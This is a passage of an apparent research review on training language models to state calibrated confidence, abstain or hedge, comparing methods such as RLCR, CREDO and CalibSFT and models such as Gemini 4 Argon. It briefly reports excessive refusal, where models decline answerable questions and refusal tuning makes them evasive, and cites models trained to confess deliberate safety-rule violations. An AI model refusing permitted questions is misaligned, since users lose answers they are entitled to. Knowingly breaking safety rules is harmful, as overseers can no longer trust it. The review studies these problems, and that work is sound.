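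The finer scale helps anyone who wants to discard doubtful answers. CREDO's confidences offered 372 possible cutoffs in mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. When the researchers kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence scores, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

In RL-ARC, the model states its confidence in the answer (c) and its confidence that its reasoning is sound (r). Lee and Lee subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the squared difference between c and r, so the model loses reward if it reports high confidence in the answer but low confidence in its reasoning. For a wrong answer, the penalty grows with r².

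The extra penalty lowers the stated confidence that maximizes the expected reward. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and both penalties have a weight of 1, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. The best stated confidence in the answer is always below the true chance unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong, so the reward is no longer proper. This downward push may help models that are overconfident. But because the push alone could lower ECE, a lower ECE doesn't prove that the second number taught the model anything about its reasoning.

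### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

The table compares plain RLVR, RLCR and the newer methods within each study. Each cell gives accuracy, with ECE in parentheses. For Ma and colleagues, the table uses the RLVR result in which the model was prompted to state its confidence.

| Study | Model and task | Plain RLVR | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% (0.37) | 62.1% (0.03) | |
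| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% (0.26) | 72.7% (0.10) | |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% (0.37) | 56.5% (0.14) | DCPO: 60.8% (0.13) |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% (0.20) | 68.2% (0.16) | DCPO: 72.2% (0.22); CREDO: 75.3% (0.09) |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% (0.18) | 55.3% (0.08) | DCPO: 57.6% (0.15); CREDO: 61.1% (0.05) |
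| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% (0.17) | 65.8% (0.14) | CaOPD: 80.3% (0.14) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% (0.30) | 61.9% (0.18) | CaOPD: 70.9% (0.13) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, science | 59.7% (0.35) | 53.4% (0.23) | CaOPD: 64.0% (0.24) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% (0.29) | 60.6% (0.21) | CaOPD: 67.6% (0.18) |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | RL-ARC: 56.5% (0.18) |
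| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | RL-ARC: 66.1% (0.15) |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled), mathematics | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | RL-ARC: 56.7% (0.25) |

RLCR has a lower ECE than plain RLVR in all twelve rows, but its accuracy is also lower in each, by 0.2 to 8.7 points. Many of these losses could individually be chance, but a loss in every row is hard to dismiss, even though some rows share a model or a test. RLCR as researchers have run it does seem to reduce accuracy somewhat.

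Training a model to state its confidence doesn't seem to require losing accuracy, though. RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is as accurate as possible and correctly states its chance of being right. *Rewarding Doubt* improved calibration while accuracy held steady, and CaOPD did the same within distillation. In the most direct test, Ma and colleagues merged DCPO's objectives, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Together, these findings suggest that the loss comes from letting the reward for confidence influence which answers the model learns to give. RL-ARC complicates this explanation because it also uses a single combined reward, yet its accuracy stayed within half a point of plain RLVR's on two of three models.

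We should be more cautious about the newer methods' results. Only DCPO has been tested by another team in these studies, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues trained each method except CREDO's ablations three times and averaged the results. DCPO kept its accuracy, but its ECE was higher than RLCR's in both subjects and slightly higher than plain RLVR's in mathematics. The bias in DCPO's reward may partly explain its higher ECE. CREDO's figures in the table come from a single run, so its lead over the three-run averages is less certain than it looks. CaOPD's lead over RLCR on science questions comes mostly from SDPO, which reached 80.6% without CaOPD. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than to tune RLCR.

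All of these models are small. Most have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the largest trained with RLCR has 14 billion, and the largest trained with CaOPD has 32 billion. Ma and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and capped responses at 3,000 tokens in their mathematics experiments. Fan and colleagues found that CREDO's calibration advantage grew with model size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but nobody in these studies trained a frontier model this way, or one that reasons at great length before answering.

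## What does a model learn when it is trained to report its confidence?

A model trained to report its confidence seems to learn how strongly it favors one answer over the others, and how often it is right on questions like those in its training. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence depends mainly on how strongly it favors an answer, so it can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Training also helps the model express a signal it already had, but it is still unclear how much that signal reveals about whether an answer is true.

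### Separating accuracy from consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities of the options. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

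consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. These invented cases have four options:

| Probabilities of options A to D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
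| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The model behaves identically in the top two rows, but it is right in one and wrong in the other.

The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model, along with a probe that reads a number between 0 and 1 from its last layer. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy, and held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing. On these topics, the trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated in words before this training. Part of this gain may come from reading the number with a probe instead of having the model write it.

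On the held-out medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it almost always picked the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training problems included harder multiplications and additions of one-digit numbers. To check, they tested every model on all the question sets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency:

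| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All sets | −0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic reported confidence that followed their accuracy only in arithmetic. The further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

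### Which signal comes first?

Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both the training topics and the held-out ones. On academic and medical questions, further training made it match accuracy almost perfectly, but only on the training questions. In arithmetic, confidence shifted to following accuracy within a few steps, and this extended to the held-out problems. Yax and colleagues compare following consistency to introspection, and following accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions.

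A model calculates the probabilities of its options from its last layer, so a probe there might simply copy them. To rule this out, the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, but its tendency to follow accuracy instead in arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. A model therefore seems to need its later layers to learn how accurate it has been.

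### Why consistent errors escape notice

A model with no other evidence can reasonably base its predicted accuracy on its consistency. If each option is correct as often as its probability suggests, the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.94 for the top two rows of the invented example and 0.30 for the last. With four options, this sum is never below 0.25. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on the medical questions never fell below 0.25 either, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. To predict a lower accuracy, it would have needed some sign that its favorite answer was wrong.

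The same arithmetic makes the correlations less conclusive. A good predictor that doesn't have the answers will tend to correlate more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, however it makes its predictions. Even a classifier that judged difficulty from the question's wording might do so, and Yax and colleagues didn't include one for comparison.

Other studies have looked for signs of such errors in a model's internal activity. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the factual errors of two open models by cause. They blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A large change meant the error came from a strong association with the subject. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he built his career. If the change was small, the answer was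 closer to a guess.

Errors from strong associations produced nearly the same internal activity as correct recall. In Llama 3, detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Models trained to refuse questions of each kind refused 82% of those that led to guesses, but only 33% of those that led to association errors. Association errors made up about a sixth of Llama's errors, but they were more common for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more often.

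Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples. As models grew, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while other errors declined. Semantic entropy was no better than chance at detecting the repeated errors. Probes trained on the same kind of question detected them less well than other errors but still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, so a model's internal activity contains some clue to the errors it repeats. That clue could again be the model's track record of errors on that kind of question.

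A second model can help detect a model's consistent errors because models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on another model's activity raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93.

### Does training only improve the translation into words?

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that a model already has a weak confidence signal before calibration training, and that training improves how the model translates it into words. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and the confidence it stated in its wrong answers changed greatly:

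| Confidence in wrong answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.1 or less | 4.7% | 33.2% |

Highly confident errors almost disappeared, though more than a third of the errors still had a confidence above 0.5. Confidence in right answers fell too, but by less. The gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers widened from 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.36, depending on the question set. (The reported drop in ECE, from 0.383 to 0.049, is less reliable, because the first figure is too low for a model whose average confidence was 0.52 above its accuracy.)

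Much of what the model learned seems to be about which questions it tends to get right, rather than which individual answers are correct. The correlation between its confidence and its success rate on a question rose from 0.18 to 0.52 after training. But when it answered the same question several times, its confidence varied only half as much as it had before training.

Guo and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after training. The change per token was concentrated on the digit that gives the confidence, and the reasoning hardly changed. They also used a logit lens, which converts the activity of intermediate layers into token probabilities as if each were the last layer. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability toward low digits for many of the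 wrong answers.

The researchers then compared the geometry of the model's activity before and after training, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. At the confidence digit, the score stayed close to 1 in every layer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but the geometry of its late layers diverged. This supports the view that training a model to state its confidence adjusts an existing structure instead of building a new one.

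The reported confidence also seems to depend on the whole response. Replacing the model's activity at the confidence digit had almost no effect on its output, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. Guo and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because they replaced the activity at one token at a time.

None of these tests shows what the existing structure represents. It could be correctness, consistency or the difficulty of the question, so the findings are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran examined the stated confidence of four non-reasoning models without calibration training, and removed the part that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether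 the answer was right. If a model reported that signal more accurately, users would learn more about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

### How habitual confidence values hold back training

A model may be poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning because it hasn't tried enough different confidence values, rather than because it lacks information about its errors. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models almost always state high confidence. They call the distribution of stated confidence values before reinforcement learning the confidence prior, and show that reinforcement learning neglects rare confidence values in the same way as rare correct solutions. The update to a value's score is the value's probability times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward, so a value that the model rarely states gets a small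 update even if it would earn a much higher reward.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 90% confidence 98 times out of 100 and 30% confidence the other two times. With the negative Brier penalty as the reward, the update for the honest value, 30%, is 0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563), or about 0.007. If the model used both values equally often, the update would be 0.09, about 13 times larger. With the original 98-to-2 split, there is also an 85% chance that the honest value doesn't appear in a group of eight responses.

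In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not improve and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. Llama 3 likewise used only seven values after Guo and colleagues trained it.

The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's result (1 if correct, 0 if not), as in DCPO. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value so the model practices the whole range. The model learns to report confidence from all these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid imitating mistakes.

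The researchers trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

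CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods without reducing their average accuracy. But RLCR without CalibSFT still raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824, so habitually reporting a narrow range of confidence values slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

### What should happen on unfamiliar subjects?

If a model's confidence on new subjects mostly reflects how consistently it answers, it should still help identify answers the model is unsure of, but miss errors the model makes consistently. The reported confidence should also become less accurate, because the same consistency can correspond to different accuracy in different subjects. When a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer might be right 95% of the time in geography and 70% of the time in law.

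In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, models trained to predict whether they knew an answer partly generalized to new tasks, but were less well calibrated on them. With CalibSFT and RLCR, the expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as high outside mathematics as within it. CalibSFT alone improved the ECE but lowered the AUROC outside mathematics below that of the untrained model.

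Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidences derived from the consistency of their own answers. Calibration and discrimination improved on new questions from the training subjects, but improved less on questions in medicine and law. Learning to state a number didn't reliably help the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. A general gain in self-knowledge should have helped with both tasks, whereas learning to translate confidence into numbers more accurately would not necessarily help with the comparison.

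### An experiment to separate the explanations

A model with self-knowledge in a strong sense would have information about its own correctness that an outside observer lacks. Xiao, Patil and colleagues found little sign of this in their 2025 paper *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy.

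*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The study looked only at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. Probes on a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than probes on the other model's activity for factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics. The method may exaggerate the advantage, because on these questions one model's success means the other's failure, so any sign of the other model's own success would mislead the probe.

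None of these studies tested what calibration training adds once consistency and track record are both held constant. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Choose subjects that were not part of the calibration training, and keep only questions to which the model gives the same answer every time, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
2. Measure how well the model's confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones, before and after calibration training.
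3. Train a second model on the first model's record of right and wrong answers in the training subjects, and have it make the same predictions.
4. Train a probe on the first model's activity before calibration training, using the same record.

If training teaches a model only to report its consistency, the AUROC should stay near 0.5. If it teaches the model its track record, the trained model should do no better than the second model. If it helps the model translate an existing signal about correctness into reported confidence, the trained model should beat the second model, and the probe should do about as well as the trained model. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that any advantage over the second model would be small for facts and absent in mathematics.

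## What does it cost a model to say "I don't know"?

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure makes fewer errors, but it also withholds answers that would have been right. Yona and colleagues define the utility tax as the share of correct answers a model must withhold to bring its errors down to a target. The tax is lower when the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, and it would be zero if the separation were perfect.

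Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more reliable on factual questions mainly because they encode more facts, and much less because they have become better at detecting which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. Developers who don't want to lose right answers therefore let their models guess. The argument covers short factual questions with clear answers, asked of models that can't look anything up.

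### How large is the loss?

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, to show how many right answers a model loses when it abstains to avoid errors. They drew each answer's confidence from a distribution that leaned high for right answers, Beta(1.8, 1), or low for wrong ones, Beta(1, 1.3). The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then adjusted the confidences until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from the overlap alone. When the simulated model abstained often enough to cut its errors from 25% of questions to 5%, it lost 52% of its right answers.

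The result is easy to check by hand. A wrong answer passes a threshold of τ with probability (1 − τ)^1.3, and a right answer fails to pass it with probability τ^1.8. Only one in five wrong answers may pass, so (1 − τ)^1.3 = 0.2 and τ is about 0.71 (the match with the AUROC is a coincidence). The model then loses 0.71^1.8, or 54%, of its right answers, which is close to the published figure.

Yona and colleagues also estimated the tax for better discrimination. For 100 questions, their figures work out as follows:

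| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers withheld | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without abstaining | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | about 28% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 71 | 5 | 24 | about 5% | 7% |

The last column shows that the 5% target is looser than it sounds, because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model skips. Keeping errors to at most 5% of the answers given would mean withholding far more right answers. With the distributions behind the 0.71 row, the model would have to withhold about 97% of them, leaving two right answers per 100 questions.

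The share of right answers lost also rises with difficulty. If the same simulated model initially got half of the questions wrong, it would lose 71% of its right answers in getting down to 5% errors.

Two models with the same AUROC can lose different shares of their right answers when they abstain to reduce errors. Suppose one model gives its highest confidence to 42% of its right answers and to no errors, and its confidence in the remaining answers doesn't separate right from wrong. Its AUROC is 0.71, and it loses 46% of its right answers when it cuts errors from 25% to 5%. A second model gives its lowest confidence to 42% of its errors and to no right answers, and its confidence in the rest also doesn't separate right from wrong. It has the same AUROC but loses 66% of its right answers for the same cut in errors. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right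 answers against errors.

Real models seem to fall within the range they describe. In studies they cite, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions and GPT-4o-mini 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. In the more recent experiment in which Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, abstaining removed 73% of the errors the model made when guessing, but also 27% of its right answers. The simulated model would have lost about 44% of its right answers for the same reduction in errors, so GPT-5-mini discriminated better, but its loss was still substantial.

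### More facts or more awareness?

Google's Gemini models support the conjecture at one step and count against it at the next. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. But according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the newer model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was still 88%, meaning it was no more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to abstain when it lacked the answer.

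The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the scores that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026, errors fell from about 40 to 22 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from 56 to 55. In the simulation, a cut in errors of that size would have meant about nine fewer right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have learned some new facts that offset part of the loss, but the change looks much more like better awareness of what it knows, or at least better use of that awareness, than like added knowledge.

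Yona and colleagues charted the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models answer nearly every question and make many errors. The more cautious ones make fewer errors but also get fewer questions right, and no model in the chart combines high accuracy with few errors. Results on AA-Omniscience were similar in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% right, and Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

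### What does Gemini 4 Argon withhold?

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced in September 2026, comes closer to the empty corner. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives its accuracy on AA-Omniscience as 50% and its hallucination rate as 15%. Here it is beside its predecessors and GPT-6 Astra, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Right among right and wrong |
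|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 77% |

MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that month, at 1%. Argon's result is more impressive because it still gets half the questions right.

Argon's discrimination depends on how many of the skipped questions it would have answered correctly. The table below shows what different guesses at that number would imply. It assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and that Argon would have got each skipped question either right or wrong.

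| Right answers if Argon answered everything | Right answers withheld | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (as many as Gemini 3 Pro got right) | 6 (11%) | 0.94 |
| 63 (as many as GPT-6 Astra) | 13 (21%) | 0.88 |
| 67 (as many as Claude Fable 5.1) | 17 (25%) | 0.84 |
| 78 | 28 (36%) | 0.71 |

For Argon's discrimination to be as poor as in the simulation, it would have to be able to answer about 78% of the questions correctly, which seems unlikely because the highest accuracy any model had reached that September was 67%. An AUROC between 0.84 and 0.94 is more plausible, at or above the top of the range Yona and colleagues found in the literature. Argon probably does discriminate better than the models they reviewed, but it probably also declines to answer a good number of questions it could get right. It got five fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it is hard to see why a newer and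 larger training run would have reduced the number it could answer.

A factual test that gives no credit for abstaining would settle much of this, because Argon would then score best by guessing. *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers launch results for tasks such as programming, legal work, financial research and video understanding, but these don't measure how many facts the model can recall. The cleanest experiment would repeat the one Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5-mini, with the same questions and an instruction to guess.

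Google's descriptions of training don't settle the question either. Google told reporters that Argon's pretraining run was the company's largest so far, which would add knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier model, lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data, but too generally to show whether abstaining earned a reward.

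Claude Fable 5.2 has since moved toward the same corner, mostly by knowing more, so models can apparently reach it by either route. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, it was right 87% of the time when it gave an answer, the same as Argon in September. Artificial Analysis now gives Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, but that figure comes from the newer question set and can't be compared with the earlier 15%.

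Whether Argon's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Argon's net score in September was 42 and GPT-6 Astra's was 43. Argon comes out ahead if an error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Training a model to abstain

In refusal tuning, developers fine-tune a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. These questions are hard to label correctly. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a developer who tests it once has a 40% chance of labeling the question unknown. Labels also go out of date, because training changes which questions the model can answer. Yona and colleagues point out that using a fixed "I don't know" for a question the model can answer trains it to express doubt it doesn't have.

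A model that declines questions it could have answered reliably is usually said to show excessive refusal. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to refuse questions about obscure facts often makes it evasive about well-known ones too, or less helpful at reasoning, programming and creative work. They don't measure this effect themselves, but recommend that anyone who proposes such a method test for it.

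Reinforcement learning can set the price of abstaining more directly. *TruthRL* (2025) uses separate rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, getting two right and four wrong and abstaining twice. The table compares an ordinary reward with one that gives 1, 0 and −1, using advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation:

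| Reply | Ordinary reward | Advantage | Three-outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

The ordinary reward discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. With the three-outcome reward, abstaining becomes more likely in this example because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the model had got four right and two wrong, the advantage of abstaining would have been −0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right. Training can't reinforce abstaining if no response in the group abstains, so a model that never abstains at the start may be slow to learn to do so.

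A reward of this kind mainly determines how cautious the model becomes. If the model gets no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, it can avoid more errors only by withholding more correct answers. Training can improve this ability, though, and did so in *Rewarding Doubt* with no loss of accuracy. However, the TriviaQA questions used there are easier than the obscure ones Yona and colleagues have in mind, and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

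An experiment by Joglekar and colleagues offers more evidence that training has limits. Models learned to "confess" to deliberate violations of safety rules, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. That is reasonable, but the failure could also come from the confession training itself, and probes can detect some errors that a model repeats every time.

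I'd expect a serious loss of reasoning ability to show up in Argon's results on other tasks, and there is little sign of one.

Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the overall index of Artificial Analysis and came first on a test of office automation, with 78%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, it scored 57%, 53 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. It trailed GPT-6 Astra by 10.5 points on two of the tests that 凤凰网 lists, one in software engineering and one in science. Nobody can say whether caution contributed to that gap without comparing Argon to a version trained to be less cautious.

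### Answering with the right amount of doubt

As an alternative to abstaining, Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty, in which a model usually answers but hedges when it is unsure. On this view, a hallucination is an error stated with confidence, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis instead.

Measuring it takes three steps. Intrinsic confidence in an answer A is the share of k repeated answers that don't contradict it:

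conf(A) = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict A) / k

Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability a reader would assign to A being true, judging only by the wording of the response. In practice, a second language model estimates it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between dec(A) and conf(A) over all claims in the response.

Suppose a model says a scientist was born in Lyon but names another city in four of ten repeated answers. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If it writes "It was Lyon" and the judge rates that wording at 0.95, its faithfulness is 0.65. Its faithfulness would be 1 if it wrote "Probably Lyon, but I'm not sure" and the judge rated that at 0.6.

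A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right over many answers, and faithful if the confidence it expresses in a single answer matches how consistently it would give that answer. A model that always states 60% confidence can be calibrated if it is right 60% of the time, but it is unfaithful whenever it would have given the same answer every time. A model can also faithfully report 60% confidence in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

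Confident mistakes remain for the same reason. If a model gives the same wrong birthplace on every attempt, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so stating the answer without hedging is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. They may make up a larger share of errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made repeated errors about as often as smaller ones, but made fewer errors of other kinds.

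The proposal is attractive because the model only has to determine how firmly it holds an answer, not whether the answer is true. Experiments by Yax and colleagues support this, because confidence trained on one set of subjects followed the model's consistency on new subjects more closely than its accuracy. Current models are far from the goal. Yona and colleagues scored the best models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure that averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence.

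They describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence, but by their formula this holds only for a model that always sounds certain. A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, better than today's best models, even though readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers it was more confident in. The measure needs to be paired with a second one that checks whether the hedges vary with the answers.

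### Objections to faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues consider the worry that their proposal would distract developers from teaching models more facts. They reply that the two aims are complementary and that developers already have strong reasons to expand what models know. They also consider the possible objection that users prefer decisive answers, and respond that the proposal doesn't cover creative work and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything around it. How readers respond to hedges is a separate empirical question.

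The third objection is that models contain a usable signal of truth, which better probes could extract. Yona and colleagues support the search for one but doubt that a single signal covers the whole range of obscure facts. Argon's result makes the objection stronger than it was when they wrote, because a developer could lower the tax with a signal that works only on the questions people ask.

The intrinsic confidence that a model's wording is supposed to match can also be too high. Post-training often narrows a model's answers, so that it repeats one answer more often than its accuracy justifies. A faithful model would then overstate its certainty to the reader. Yona and colleagues list preserving the base model's uncertainty as an open problem, but their case for keeping uncertain answers assumes that intrinsic confidence is well calibrated.

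A harder objection is that hedging moves the tax to the reader. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that hedged wherever it would have abstained would give these answers to 100 questions:

| Wording | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36 | 5 |
| Hedged | 39 | 20 |

The reader now has all 75 right answers, and only five of the errors sound certain. But 39 of the right answers are hedged unnecessarily, and a reader who needs to avoid errors has to check all 59 hedged answers to find the 20 that are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, there would be 41 to check. For a reader who can't check, a hedged answer may be little more useful than "I don't know". Finer hedges would help by showing which of the 59 are nearly certain and which are close to guesses, but how well they could do this again depends on the discrimination that Yona and colleagues hoped not to need.

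## Does reducing confident errors make a model less creative?

A model can make fewer confident errors without becoming less creative, but some common ways of reducing errors make its writing less varied. The clearest losses come from making its word choice less random and from post-training that favors familiar text.

### Doubt about a fact and openness in a story

A model spreads probability over possible next tokens both when it is unsure where a scientist was born and when it begins a story. Only one birthplace is right, so any probability on the others risks an error. Many openings to a story may be equally good, and spreading probability over them lets the model's stories vary. Semantic entropy would be just as high for ten different openings as for ten different birthplaces.

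Temperature, the usual setting for randomness, also treats the two cases alike. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives Lyon 60%, Dijon 30% and Nantes 10%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. If Lyon is right, the error rate falls from 40% to 22%. If the probabilities are instead for three good openings, there are no errors to remove, and the effective number of openings (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

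If the right answer is Dijon, the lower temperature raises the error rate from 70% to 80%. Lowering the temperature removes arbitrary errors, but it makes a model repeat its most likely mistake more often.

### Can a model write everything valid and nothing else?

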